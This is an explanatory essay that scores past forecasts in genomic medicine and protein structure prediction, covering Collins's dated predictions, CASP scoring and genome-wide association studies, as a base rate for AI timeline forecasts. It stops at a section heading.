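# Forecasts in Genomics and Protein Structure as a Base Rate for AI Predictions

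## The two fields and how a forecast is scored

In June 2000 a public consortium and a private company announced working drafts of the human genome, and many experts expected the data to transform the treatment of common diseases within a decade or two. Medicine changed more slowly. Structural biology, the study of the shapes of biological molecules, advanced faster than expected. In 2020 a computer program predicted many protein shapes about as accurately as laboratories measure them. *Protein folds vs. protein folding* (Chen, Hassan and colleagues, 2022) later reported that few people had thought this possible. People who forecast the progress of artificial intelligence face a similar task and can compare their own cases with these two.

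### Genes and the Human Genome Project

DNA is the long molecule that carries hereditary information in the order of its bases, four kinds of chemical unit that pair up across the molecule's two strands. An organism's complete set of DNA is its genome. According to Genetics Home Reference's *The Human Genome Project*, the human genome has more than 3 billion base pairs, and every cell with a nucleus contains a copy. Genes are stretches of DNA, and most genes hold instructions for making proteins. Sequencing is the laboratory process of reading the bases in order.

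Any two people's DNA matches at about 99.9% of its 3 billion positions, which leaves about 3 million differences, called variants. Collins, McKusick and Jegalian wrote in *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science*, an essay from the time of the draft genome, that researchers expected these variants to hold many of the clues to inherited risk. Francis Collins, the first author, led the American side of the sequencing effort. Changes in a single gene cause some diseases, such as cystic fibrosis and Huntington disease, and geneticists could track those through affected families. Many genes contribute to diabetes, heart disease and most cancers, along with diet and surroundings, so these diseases show no clear pattern in family trees.

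*The Fortunes of Genomic Medicine* (Sturdy, 2025), a history of the field in Britain, traces the decision to sequence the whole genome to the expectation that a full sequence would lead to more powerful ways of finding risk factors for common diseases. The Human Genome Project formally began in 1990. Its aims included determining the full sequence, identifying all the genes in it and storing the results in databases (*What is the Human Genome Project?*). Congress set a target date of 2005, and the estimated cost was $3 billion, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute's *Human Genome Project FAQ*. The technology available in 1990 was not capable of sequencing the whole genome, so the project's leaders planned intermediate milestones, starting with maps of the genome that would be useful to disease researchers even before the sequence was finished. They completed the project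 in 2003.

### Protein structure, and why it is not the same as folding

Most genes affect the body through the proteins they encode. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty standard kinds. The chain can be hundreds or even thousands of units long, and biologists call each unit a residue. The chain folds into a three-dimensional structure in which residues far apart along the chain may lie side by side (Rennie and Oliver, 2025, *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution*). This shape largely determines what the protein can do and which drugs might bind to it.

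A protein's sequence is much easier to determine than its structure. A laboratory can work out the amino acid sequence from the DNA, but measuring the protein's shape means isolating it and examining it with X-rays, electron beams or powerful magnets, which can take years for a single protein. The Protein Data Bank, the public archive of measured structures, holds a little over 200,000 entries, while many millions of sequences are known. Protein structure prediction aims to close that gap by computing the shape from the sequence.

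Explaining how the chain reaches that shape is a different problem. Even a small protein could in principle take up an enormous number of arrangements, yet it reaches the right one on a biological timescale after trying only a few. A program can predict the final shape without modelling how the chain folds. Chen and colleagues compare this to skipping to a film's last scene, where the viewer learns how the story ends but not why. People use "protein folding" for both problems, which *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* calls a misnomer. In *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021) thought the objection that a solution must include understanding was a matter of semantics, though they agreed that much about folding remained open.

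A forecast's score depends heavily on what its terms mean. Suppose a biologist said in 2005 that nobody would solve "the protein folding problem" before 2030. On the evidence of 2020, that forecast was badly wrong if the problem was to predict a protein's structure, but it still stood if the problem was to explain how a protein folds.

### CASP and the GDT_TS score

Unlike most fields, protein structure prediction has a regular public test in which the answers are withheld until the predictions are in. In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress, but their methods did not work as well in real use, and some of the successes might have been "postdiction", meaning that the predictors already knew the structures. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* points out that testing against published structures can bias a method towards the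 known answer even when researchers are careful. In 1994 a group led by John Moult of the University of Maryland set up CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, to remove that risk.

A round takes place every two years. Experimental laboratories tell the organisers about structures they have just solved or are about to solve, and the organisers release only the sequences. Research groups then have a limited time, typically three weeks according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, to compute and submit their models. Independent assessors, who know each group only by a number, compare the models with the measured structures. Assessors may not compete in the parts they judge. For the 2026 round, CASP barred the laboratories from revealing their data in papers, preprints or conference material until the modelling phase had ended. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning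 in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that 110 research groups made more than 128,000 submissions on 101 targets in the 2024 round.

The organisers choose proteins that will challenge current methods, so a typical CASP target is harder than a typical newly solved protein, and their standard for "hard" changes as methods improve. Some targets have a relative whose structure is already in the archive and can serve as a template, while "free modelling" targets have none. Any extrapolation from CASP scores over the years therefore has to account for changes in the targets as well as improvements in methods.

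The main score is GDT_TS, short for global distance test, total score. A computer lays the predicted structure over the measured one as closely as it can. It then takes one particular carbon atom in each residue and measures how far the predicted position lies from the true one, in ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, roughly the width of an atom). With P1, P2, P4 and P8 standing for the percentages of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place,

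GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

If a model of a 200-residue protein places 90 residues within 1 ångström, 130 within 2, 170 within 4 and 190 within 8, the percentages are 45, 65, 85 and 95, and the score is their average, 72.5. The bands are nested, so a residue within 1 ångström gets full credit, one between 1 and 2 gets three quarters, one between 2 and 4 gets half, one between 4 and 8 gets a quarter, and one beyond 8 gets none. A badly misplaced loose end therefore lowers the score by no more than its share of the chain. An older measure, the root mean square deviation, squares the distances before averaging them, so a few badly placed residues can give an otherwise good model a poor result.

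Lupas and colleagues, who served as assessors in 2020, give a rough guide to the scores. A score of about 20 means a largely random model. At 50 the overall course of the chain is right, at 70 the model is accurate both overall and locally, and above 80 the details are increasingly correct. There is less agreement on which score counts as equal to experiment. The AI company DeepMind (2020) reported that Moult's informal threshold was about 90. The organisers' press release, CASP's *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020), explained that above 90 the remaining differences are about the size of ordinary experimental error. Lupas and colleagues set the threshold at 95, yet they also described the winning program's median of 92.4 that year as within the experimental range. A forecast of "as good as experiment" that gave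 no number would therefore have been open to dispute.

A score of 100 is highly unlikely, as CASP notes, because measured structures contain errors of their own. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found almost no gain for single proteins between 2022 and 2024 and attributed this to the limits of the measurements. A forecast with a threshold of 99 might therefore never come true, however good the methods became.

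### What makes a forecast scorable

A forecast needs a date, a threshold and an agreed way to tell whether the threshold has been met. CASP makes the last two easy to specify. A forecast of "a median GDT_TS above 90 by the 2020 round" leaves very little to dispute. Several of the Human Genome Project's internal goals were almost as precise. One of them, listed in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Human Genome Project Information Archive*, was a capacity to sequence 500 million bases a year at under 25 cents per finished base. With a target year added, that goal could be checked against output and cost records.

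Medical forecasts tend to be less precise. For instance, Collins and colleagues wrote that by 2020 doctors would routinely use genetics to predict responses to "many drugs", which gives a date but doesn't specify how many drugs. Such a forecast is still worth scoring if the scorer states the threshold used and acknowledges that another reader might choose a different one.

A capability forecast predicts when a technology will reach a technical performance level, such as a price per genome or a test score. An impact forecast predicts when a technology will change results in the world, such as treatments in use or lives saved. A new treatment has to go through trials, get regulatory approval and change doctors' habits, and a better sequencing machine removes none of these steps. Averaging the two kinds of forecast together would hide any difference between them.

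### The timing ratio

The timing ratio is the actual wait divided by the forecast wait, both counted from the year of the forecast. The ratio is below 1 if the event came early and above 1 if it came late.

Suppose a cardiologist says in 2000 that by 2010 half of all heart patients will receive a drug chosen to suit their genes. The forecast wait is ten years. If the share reaches half in 2015, the actual wait is fifteen years and the ratio of actual to forecast wait is 1.5. If it reaches half in 2006, the ratio is 0.6. Using a ratio puts short and long forecasts on one scale, since a five-year delay is a serious miss on a five-year forecast and a small one on a fifty-year forecast. However, a trivial delay can give a very short forecast a high ratio.

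Now suppose that the event still has not happened at the end of 2026. Twenty-six years have passed, so the ratio is at least 26/10, or 2.6, and this minimum rises by 0.1 with every further year. Statisticians call such an observation censored, because its final value is unknown and the event may never happen. Leaving out censored forecasts makes the average ratio too low. Imagine ten forecasts like the cardiologist's, of which six came true with an average ratio of 1.2 and four are still pending at 2.6 or more. Including those four at 2.6 raises the average from 1.2 to 1.76, and the true average must be higher still.

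We learn much less from a forecast whose date is still far off. If someone predicted in 2020 that an event would come in 2040, and it hasn't happened by the end of 2026, the ratio is at least 0.3, which rules out only a very early arrival. If someone merely doubted that an event would ever happen, they gave no forecast wait, so the ratio can't be calculated. This is a problem for protein structure, where much of the reported pessimism took this form.

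A collection of timing ratios can supply a base rate, meaning how often, or by how much, something happened in comparable past cases. Those cases are called the reference class, and choosing them takes judgement. For example, the Human Genome Project took thirteen years instead of the planned fifteen, a ratio of about 0.87. It could be grouped with large public engineering projects or with biomedical forecasts, which are quite different sets of cases. Even a well-chosen reference class is weak evidence if it has only a handful of members.

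### Predictions, targets and promises

Some statements about the future are targets rather than predictions. The Human Genome Project's date of 2005 was a target, set by people who could spend money to meet it, and Collins and colleagues admitted that in 1990 there had been very little reason for confidence in it. Meeting a target early shows good management and perhaps a cautious plan, but it is weaker evidence of foresight.

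Promises are even less like forecasts. When the draft genome was announced in 2000, President Clinton said that genome science would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention, and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases". Sturdy analyzes such statements using the sociology of expectations, which studies how claims about the future shape what scientists and funders do in the present. He writes that a promise is "not just a prediction; it is a commitment" that rallies support and directs funding. He declines to tally which promises came true because, on this view, they had served their main purpose once the funding arrived. He thinks researchers sincerely held the hopes behind them.

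Scoring a promise as a forecast therefore measures belief and salesmanship together. The two are hard to separate when the best-informed forecasters are also seeking funds, as the leaders of the genome project were. A date and a threshold help because they make it possible to show that a claim was wrong. Sturdy notes that the promised benefits of large genetic studies of common disease usually had no date, so no one could call them late. Promises can also affect when they are fulfilled, because the money they raise may speed up the work.

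### AI timeline forecasts

An AI timeline forecast predicts when AI will reach a stated level of ability or effect. It can be a capability forecast, such as the year a system will pass a particular mathematics examination, or an impact forecast, such as the year AI will do half the work that accountants do now. Forecasters often give probabilities instead of a single year, such as a 10% chance by one date and a 50% chance by a later one. The 50% year can then be used as the forecast date in a timing ratio, although this discards the spread of the forecaster's probabilities. A timing ratio cannot be calculated for "Human-level AI by 2040" until someone specifies which tasks count and who will judge them.

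## What was forecast for genomic medicine, and what happened

Francis Collins made many of the forecasts for genomic medicine that specified a date. He restated them for different audiences between 1999 and 2003, and his changes in wording affect how well the forecasts score.

### The patient of 2010

In May 1999, when about 15% of the human sequence was available, Collins gave the Shattuck Lecture, *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project* (Collins, 1999), to the Massachusetts Medical Society. To show family doctors how the genome would affect their daily work, he described an imaginary patient called John, who visits his doctor in 2010.

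John is 23, has high cholesterol and has smoked a pack of cigarettes a day for six years. Heart attacks run on his father's side of the family, and his father died at 48. John agrees to 15 genetic tests for illnesses that doctors know how to prevent and declines 10 for illnesses they can't prevent. A week later he learns that his risk of prostate cancer is 0.4 times the average and his risk of Alzheimer's disease 0.3 times, but his risk of coronary artery disease is 2.5 times the average, his risk of colon cancer 4 times and his risk of lung cancer 6 times. His lifetime chance of lung cancer is 40%. His doctor prescribes drugs chosen to suit his genes, and these bring his heart risk down to normal. He will have a colonoscopy every year from the age of 45. Because of the lung cancer result, he joins a support group and gives up smoking.

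Collins stated in a note that some of the genes in John's results were hypothetical. For the scene to come true, researchers had to find such genes within eleven years, and patients had to act on their test results. Collins was more cautious about treatment. He called new gene therapies and drugs "the real payoff" of genetic research but expected them to need many more years of work and gave no date.

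Collins also discussed a problem that had already arisen in testing for hereditary haemochromatosis, a disease in which the body stores too much iron. It seemed ideal for mass testing because one mutation accounts for most cases and doctors can treat it by drawing blood, but some people with the mutation suffer severe organ damage while others show no signs of illness. Collins wanted more research before anyone screened whole populations. The same problem would arise with tests like John's.

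### The list by decade

Around 2000 Collins drew up a longer list of forecasts, arranged by decade. He later showed science writers the entries for 2010, 2020 and 2030 in the slides for *Perspectives on the Human Genome Project* (Collins, 2010). By 2020 he expected routine prediction of drug responses and cancer treatment matched to the "molecular fingerprint" of each tumour. By 2030 he expected a computer model of the human cell to replace many laboratory experiments and the average life span to reach 90. A 2021 review of the list in the trade publication GEN included entries that are not on those slides: successful gene therapy for a few conditions by 2010, a complete genome for under $1,000 by 2030, and gene therapies or gene-based drugs for most diseases by 2040.

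Collins made similar forecasts to doctors and the public. In *Implications of the Human Genome Project for Medical Science*, Collins and McKusick (2001) predicted in the American Medical Association's journal that genetic prediction of disease risk and drug response would reach mainstream medicine "in the next decade or so". They expected "designer drugs", aimed at molecular pathways that genomic research had shown to go wrong, soon after. In their version for general readers, Collins and colleagues also predicted that within five to seven years scientists would begin to find genes for some of the most common illnesses. According to Progress Educational Trust's *Genetic predictions*, Collins gave dates at a conference in Lyon of 2010 for tests for common diseases and 2020 for prescriptions tailored to a patient's genes.

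### What the politicians promised

The best-known forecasts of the period gave no specific dates. At the White House ceremony in June 2000, President Clinton said doctors would increasingly be able to cure Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, diabetes and cancer "in coming years", and called it "conceivable" that his listeners' grandchildren would know cancer only as a constellation (The White House, *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England*, 2000). Blair, quoted by Sturdy, spoke of a medical revolution with implications that "far surpass even the discovery of antibiotics". Craig Venter, who led the private sequencing effort at Celera Genomics, saw "at least the potential" to reduce cancer deaths to zero "during our lifetimes".

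Less than an hour later, a reporter asked the scientists when the big breakthroughs would start. Their answers, recorded in the White House's *White House Press Briefing* (2000), were more careful than the speeches. Venter hoped for some results within a few years but said that the diseases "we care about the most" could take longer, because researchers would have to understand how tens of thousands of genes work together. Collins predicted that within ten years people would have the potential to find out which conditions they were at increased genetic risk for. Collins later wrote that the president had been wise not to attach timetables.

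### The forecasts scored

The table lists twelve of the dated forecasts. Ratios marked "at least" are for events that had not happened by the end of 2026, and are rounded down.

| Forecast and year made | Due | Outcome by 2026 | Timing ratio | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers begin to find genes for common illnesses (2000) | 2005–2007 | Happened by 2007 | 1.0–1.4 | Capability |
| A complete genome costs under $1,000 (2000) | 2030 | Happened in 2014 | 0.47 | Capability |
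| Predictive tests exist for a dozen conditions (2000) | 2010 | Happened by 2010 | 1.0 or less | Capability |
| Validated predictive tests exist for a dozen common conditions (2003) | 2010 | Not met | At least 3.2 | Capability |
| Family doctors use risk profiles like John's (1999) | 2010 | Not met | At least 2.4 | Impact |
| US law bans genetic discrimination (2000) | 2010 | Happened in 2008 | 0.8 | Neither |
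| Gene therapy succeeds for a few conditions (2000) | 2010 | Second US approval in 2019 | 1.9 | Impact |
| Doctors predict drug response as standard practice for many drugs (2000) | 2020 | Not met | At least 1.3 | Impact |
| Every tumour gets a molecular fingerprint and treatment to match (2000) | 2020 | Met for some cancers only | At least 1.3 | Impact |
| Gene-based designer drugs reach the market for diabetes and hypertension (2000) | 2020 | Not met on a strict reading | At least 1.3 | Impact |
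| Genetics transforms the diagnosis of mental illness (2000) | 2020 | Not met | At least 1.3 | Impact |
| Average life span reaches 90 (2000) | 2030 | Not yet due | At least 0.86 | Impact |

Several of these outcomes depend on the threshold chosen. For gene therapy, "a few" here means two FDA approvals, which GEN dates to 2017, for a rare inherited blindness, and 2019, for spinal muscular atrophy. GEN describes the forecast as coming true "just a little later" than Collins expected, but the wait was nearly twice as long as he forecast. Counting successful trials instead of approved products would give a lower ratio of actual to forecast time.

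Mary Relling of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital told GEN in 2021 that genetic testing for drug response before prescription "remains relatively rare", although her own hospital did it. She blamed patchy insurance cover and doctors' uncertainty about what to do with the results. The ratio of 1.3 is based on the assumption that testing has not become routine since then.

The forecast for cancer was closer to what happened. Jesse Salk, an oncologist who also runs a sequencing company, told GEN that doctors routinely use molecular markers to choose treatments for colorectal, lung and breast cancers. But Collins and colleagues had expected that every tumour would have its molecular fingerprint taken and that treatment would be individually targeted to it. In 2025 Sturdy found that genomics had made treatment much more targeted across a range of tumour types and had greatly improved outcomes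 for a few cancers, but that its overall effect on outcomes was limited.

Forecasts of "gene-based" drugs are harder to score. According to WORLD's *Humbled science*, Collins told Congress in 2003 that such drugs were "likely to be available" by 2020 for diabetes, Alzheimer's disease and hypertension. But in his 1999 lecture he had applied the phrase to products such as human insulin made with recombinant DNA, on sale since 1982, and by that definition a gene-based drug for diabetes already existed. The forecast is only worth scoring if it means a drug designed around a genetic finding about the disease.

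The forecast for mental illness is a clearer miss, because psychiatrists still diagnose it mainly from symptoms. But researchers have learned something about its causes from genetics. *Human Molecular Genetics and Genomics* (2021), a review, credits genetic associations with pointing to the pruning of connections between brain cells in schizophrenia.

All six impact forecasts that have fallen due missed their dates, and five still haven't come true. Three of the four capability forecasts came true early or roughly on time. The fourth, the 2003 forecast of validated tests for common conditions, was late partly because the tests remained too inaccurate. That is a technical problem, so regulators and doctors' habits don't explain the whole delay. One man made all twelve forecasts, alone or with co-authors, and many rest on the same belief about how genes cause common disease, so they amount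 to far fewer than twelve independent cases.

### Why the graders disagree

In April 2010 Collins (2010), in *Has the revolution arrived?*, copied out six forecasts that he had made for that year and judged that all had come true, "with some caveats". He had expected:

- predictive genetic tests for a dozen conditions;
- ways to reduce the risk for several of them;
- many primary-care providers beginning to practise genetic medicine;
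- wide availability of genetic testing of embryos, with fierce debate about its limits;
- an American ban on genetic discrimination;
- unequal access to genetic medicine, especially in the developing world.

In the same article he wrote that the Human Genome Project had "not yet directly affected the health care of most individuals". Both judgements can be correct, because the six forecasts required so little. A test is "available" if a laboratory sells it, even if it predicts little or no doctor orders it. "Begin to practise" sets no minimum. Access to medicine was already unequal, so the forecast of unequal access could come true without any change. The forecast of a ban was the riskiest of the six and the easiest to check, and President Bush signed the ban into law in May 2008.

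Collins had also made harder versions of the first forecast. In the essay for general readers, he predicted tests for "many common conditions" by 2010. In Global Agenda (2003), he expected "validated" tests for as many as a dozen common conditions. The version he graded in 2010 included neither "validated" nor "common". The forecast about discrimination also had a harder version. He predicted a "ban" in his article, but the slide he showed two months later had "reasonably effective" federal solutions to both discrimination and privacy.

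Other assessments that spring were mixed. HealthDay (2010) agreed that most of the six predictions had come true and pointed to tests for mutations in the genes BRCA1 and BRCA2 that greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. But it also quoted Robert Marion, a geneticist in New York, who said doctors still could not predict who was at risk of coronary artery disease, stroke or asthma. Scientific American noted in Collins's defence that nobody at the ceremony had promised cures by 2010, though it called progress on personalised treatment disappointing.

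*The efficacy of predicting gene prediction*, a 2010 blog post, assessed each of the six forecasts less forgivingly. It conceded that dozens of genetic tests existed but questioned their accuracy. It also argued that diet and exercise reduced the risk of diabetes long before anyone sequenced a genome, and that embryo testing did not come from the project. John's doctor, it added, already knew about his heart risk from his family history before John took any genetic test. That is a fair objection to the medical value of the tests, but it isn't evidence that a forecast of their availability was wrong.

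Joyner and Paneth (2019), in *Promises, promises, and precision medicine*, graded a different document. Michael Joyner is an anaesthesiologist and Nigel Paneth an epidemiologist, and both work outside genomics. They took a diagram from the 1999 lecture that traced the path from a disease gene to tests, prevention, drugs and gene therapy, and they examined the assumption behind each step. They judged the assumptions unsound:

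- Common diseases had turned out to involve hundreds of variants, which together explained only a small part of the differences in who fell ill.
- Genetic scores for coronary heart disease added little to traditional ways of estimating risk.
- Trials of genetic dosing for warfarin, a blood thinner for which the dose matters a great deal, had shown no benefit.
- A randomised trial of cancer treatment guided by tumour sequencing had found no advantage over conventional treatment.
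- A meta-analysis of 18 studies gave no support to the idea that people change their behaviour when they learn their genetic risk.
- No one since 1999 had found a gene that multiplied the risk of lung cancer by six, as in John's case. Smoking itself multiplies it by 20 to 100, and that had not persuaded John to stop.

They acknowledged promising gene therapies for several rare diseases and new drugs for cystic fibrosis, but objected to the cost. Overall they found "no impact" of the genome project on life expectancy or any other public health measure. Improving public health is a much higher standard than making treatments available, but it is not unfair to apply it to Collins, who had forecast an average life span of 90. It is less fair as a judgement on timing, because the lecture gave no date for gene therapy or new drugs and so cannot by itself show that his forecasts of them were late.

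Two years later, GEN's reviewers called the list "fairly accurate overall". They examined two forecasts for 2010, the one about gene therapy and another about a national coalition that would teach doctors genetics. Neither was among the six that Collins had graded. The coalition had closed in 2013 for lack of money. Laura Hercher, who trains researchers in human genetics, said doctors' understanding of genetics remained "well short of the goal".

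The six specialists whom GEN consulted did not all share its overall verdict. Hercher and Relling, who work at a college and a hospital, gave the two least favourable assessments. The other four, who ran or had co-founded companies in sequencing, gene therapy or anti-ageing supplements, were more positive. One, the head of a gene therapy company, told GEN that a world without genetic disease "feels within reach". Six people are too few to establish a pattern, but the four with companies had an interest in the answer, as Collins did in 2010 when he ran the National Institutes of Health.

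The three main graders largely agree about the facts, but they graded different things. Collins graded a list of modest claims, Joyner and Paneth graded the reasoning behind an ambitious scenario, and GEN graded a mixture that included the $1,000 genome, which had arrived sixteen years earlier than forecast.

Collins's largest claim was not on any of these lists. Joyner and Paneth quote him as saying in 2000 that "a complete transformation in therapeutic medicine" would come in perhaps 15 or 20 years (2015 to 2020). In 2010 he told HealthDay that most of the revolution lay ahead "in the next 10 to 20 years" (2020 to 2030). If he meant the same revolution, the far end of his forecast had moved back by ten years. He explained the gap with what he called the First Law of Technology, that people overestimate the short-term effects of a new technology and underestimate the long-term ones. The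 record in the table fits the claim about short-term effects, but the claim about long-term effects can't be tested without specifying when the long term begins.

### The sceptics of 2000

Some experts expected much less at the time. On 13 July 2000, less than three weeks after the White House ceremony, Neil Holtzman and Theresa Marteau published "Will genetics revolutionize medicine?" in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They thought genetic information would be useful chiefly in rare disorders, where having the variant makes the disease almost inevitable, and would do little to predict, prevent or treat common diseases such as diabetes and most cancers.

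They based this partly on the many causes of common diseases. Plenty of people who carry a risk variant stay healthy and plenty who lack it fall ill, so a test for the variant tells a patient little. They also cited the small part that genetics still played in ordinary medicine after ten years of the genome project.

Holtzman had chaired the government's Task Force on Genetic Testing, whose work Collins cited with approval in the Shattuck Lecture. Earlier in 2000, he had argued in *Genetic Testing*, an editorial for family doctors, that understanding patients, including their social environment, was more likely to improve their health than the drugs they received. Steve Jones, a British geneticist, gave similar warnings to health officials on both sides of the Atlantic. One part of his report, *Genetics in Medicine* (Jones, 2000), is headed "DNA Is Simple, But Illness Is Complicated".

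Holtzman and Marteau's forecast had no date, so it has no timing ratio, but twenty-six years is a reasonable period over which to test it. They were largely right about common disease. Sturdy recounts that when the first big British study of seven common disorders reported in 2007, its researchers saw "limited potential" for clinically useful prediction. Scientists have since added up many small genetic risks into a single score for each person, but according to Sturdy, the dominant view in 2025 was still that these scores have low medical value.

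Their case was weaker outside common disease. Testing for harmful BRCA mutations became standard even though they do not make cancer inevitable, and HealthDay reported that preventive surgery can remove almost all of the added risk. Rare disorders also turned out to be a large field. *Human Molecular Genetics and Genomics* reports that more than 5,000 rare diseases have a known gene, and these discoveries have helped with diagnosis, advice to couples and, in some cases, treatment.

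"No revolution" is also an easier forecast to get right than a revolution by a given year, since most predicted revolutions come late or never. The sceptics deserve more credit for their reasons than for the forecast itself, because they identified the weakness that later undermined the tests for common disease. Collins had described the same weakness in haemochromatosis but had not applied it to John.

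### How the promises narrowed

According to Sturdy's history of the field in Britain, researchers first responded to the disappointing early studies of common disease by looking for rarer variants with larger effects. A second British project, launched in 2010, found few of them, and its researchers reported in 2015 that studies of that size offered few "quick wins". In Sturdy's account, advocates then talked less about transforming medicine and more about understanding the biology of disease.

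Official enthusiasm moved to cancer and rare diseases, which had received less attention during the excitement about common disease. In December 2012 the British government announced what became the 100,000 Genomes Project, with £100 million of initial funding, to sequence the genomes of National Health Service patients. The health service still spoke of transforming healthcare, but now only for people with these conditions. The promises about common disease had been undated, but the new project was to put its findings into ordinary care "at the fastest possible pace".

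The narrower promise did better, mainly in diagnosis. By 2016 a British study had analysed the genomes of 12,000 children with severe, undiagnosed developmental disorders, and it found a genetic diagnosis for around 40% of them. More than 30 of the conditions were previously unknown. A diagnosis can end years of inconclusive tests and help a family get support, but it often doesn't lead to treatment. Sturdy found that for the great majority of rare-disease patients, measurably better treatment was still "more a matter of promise than actuality". In October 2026, Noah Fromson of HealthLab similarly wrote that gene therapies were already changing care but that only a fraction of more than 6,000 rare genetic disorders had treatable targets.

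The economic promise of genomics has held up better than the medical one. British ministers backed genomics from the start partly because they expected jobs, investment and a stronger drug industry. In 2017 England's chief medical officer listed the wider benefits of genomic medicine, with investment and job creation near the top and cost-effective treatment last. Sturdy thinks the field is already fulfilling the economic promise to the extent that it has attracted companies and capital, but he regards the gains in public health as marginal for the money spent.

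His account is mainly about England, and not everyone sees the same retreat elsewhere. *Will Precision Medicine Lead to a Healthier Population?*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, described the claims for genomics as having "only accelerated" in the twenty years after the White House ceremony. Where the promises did narrow, people had seen the early results and settled on rare disease and cancer, the fields in which genomics worked best. Someone who scored only the promises of 2012 would therefore find a much better record than the forecasters of 2000 earned, because the failed claims about common disease had dropped out by then.

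## Why common diseases did not come down to a few genes

Geneticists around 2000 knew that diabetes and heart disease are not caused by a single gene, but many expected the genes involved to be few enough to list and to have effects large enough to test for. The failed forecasts about common disease shared this assumption.

### The common disease, common variant hypothesis

This idea is called the common disease, common variant hypothesis. The textbook chapter *Genome-Wide Association Studies* states a weak form of it, that variants common in the population probably influence common disorders. Research planners relied on a stronger form, which the review *What Can Genome-Wide Association Studies Tell Us about the Genetics of Common Disease* describes as the assumption that "relatively few common variants" account for much of the genetic variation in a disease.

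Two kinds of evidence supported it, and the review described both as thin. Researchers had already found a few common variants that affect common diseases, such as a version of the gene APOE that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. The other was an argument from human history. Our ancestors were once a population of perhaps 10,000, which could hold only a few versions of any disease gene, and then their numbers grew very quickly. Natural selection steadily removes variants that cause severe disease early in life, and new mutations replace them. It has little effect on variants that do mild harm late in life, so the few old versions should have survived and now be common.

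The argument concerns how many variants to expect at each gene, but it puts no limit on the number of genes. Its premises were also doubtful. According to the meeting report *Sifting the significance from the data*, the geneticist Michael Krawczak called it highly implausible that the population had grown in a single sudden burst and that selection had played only a small part.

### How a genome-wide association study works

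A genome-wide association study, or GWAS, looks for risk variants without guessing in advance where they are. Researchers collect DNA from people with a disease (cases) and people without it (controls). A chip reads each person's DNA at several hundred thousand positions where people commonly differ. It can skip the rest because neighbouring stretches of DNA tend to be inherited together, so one variant can stand in for those around it. Researchers then compare how often each variant occurs in the two groups. If 30% of the copies of a position among controls carry a variant, and 34% among cases do, each copy of the variant is associated with about 1.2 times the odds of disease.

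A hit identifies a region of the genome but not which gene in it matters. More than 80% of hits fall outside the parts of genes that code for proteins, according to *Child Development and Molecular Genetics*.

Testing common variants amounts to running roughly a million independent tests. At the usual statistical threshold of 0.05, or one in twenty, that many tests would produce thousands of false hits. Geneticists therefore divide 0.05 by a million and accept a hit only if chance alone would produce one that strong less than once in 20 million tests.

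For a trait measured on a scale, such as height, the share of the variation that one variant explains is

variance explained = 2p(1 − p)β²

Here p is the variant's frequency and β is the change in the trait associated with each copy, in standard deviations. A person carries zero, one or two copies, and the variance in the number of copies across the population is 2p(1 − p). Multiplying this by β² gives the trait variance that the variant accounts for. Because the trait's total variance is 1 in these units, the result is a share of the total.

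Take a variant with a frequency of 0.3 that shifts height by 0.05 standard deviations, about a third of a centimetre. It explains 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.0025 = 0.00105, or about 0.1% of the variation, and it would take some 380 such variants to explain 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting one of them at the strict threshold, a study needs about 39.6 divided by the share explained, which comes to 38,000 people. (The 39.6 is the square of 5.45 + 0.84, the number of standard errors needed to pass the threshold plus a margin for the 80%.)

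Under the strong hypothesis, ten variants that each explained 4% would also account for 40%, and a study of about 1,000 people could find each of them. A doctor could then test for all ten. On that view, forecasts of useful tests within a decade were reasonable.

### The first large studies

An early result fitted the hope that common diseases would come down to a few genes. In 2005 a GWAS with only 96 cases and 50 controls found a variant with a large effect on age-related macular degeneration, a disease that destroys central vision.

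The Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, a group of more than 50 British research teams, ran a much bigger test. It compared about 2,000 patients with each of seven diseases to the same 3,000 controls, at about 500,000 positions in the genome. The diseases were bipolar disorder, coronary artery disease, Crohn's disease, high blood pressure, rheumatoid arthritis and the two main types of diabetes. In June 2007 the consortium reported 24 regions with strong links to disease. Nine were linked to Crohn's disease, seven to type 1 diabetes and none to high blood pressure.

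Sturdy calls these results "distinctly double-edged". The method plainly worked, since other groups confirmed most of the regions. But each copy of a variant typically raised the odds of disease by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.5, and even those figures were probably too high, because a variant that happens to look strong in one sample is more likely to pass the threshold. If each copy raised the odds by a factor of 1.2, someone would need about ten more risk copies than the average person to reach the sixfold risk of lung cancer that Collins had imagined for John. The best-known diabetes variant would by itself make a patient's sibling only 3% more likely than average to have the disease.

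To check how much its findings depended on sample size, the consortium also drew random subsets of its data and counted how many of 16 strong hits would still have passed its threshold. With 1,000 cases and 1,000 controls, it expected about six to pass. Larger studies would therefore find more variants, most of them even weaker.

Matthew Brown, one of the study's principal investigators, said the study had found more than half of the genetics of type 1 diabetes (McDonald, 2007, *Common variants, common disease*). He expected the method to identify most genes for most common diseases.

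The chips of 2007 mostly missed rarer variants. *The UK10K project identifies rare variants in health and disease* describes the second British project, which sequenced DNA from nearly 10,000 people to find them. It read the whole genomes of 3,781 healthy volunteers and the protein-coding parts of about 6,000 people with rare diseases, severe obesity, autism or schizophrenia. It examined 31 traits in the healthy volunteers, such as cholesterol and blood sugar levels. Associations in 27 regions passed its threshold, and only two were new. The project found no variants with a frequency of 1% to 5% that had large effects, "in contrast to previous projections".

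This was good evidence against strong variants that one person in twenty or fifty might carry, but weaker evidence against rarer ones. At a frequency of 0.5%, the study could reliably detect a variant only if each copy shifted the trait by about 1.2 standard deviations, which for height would be more than 8 centimetres.

### Missing heritability

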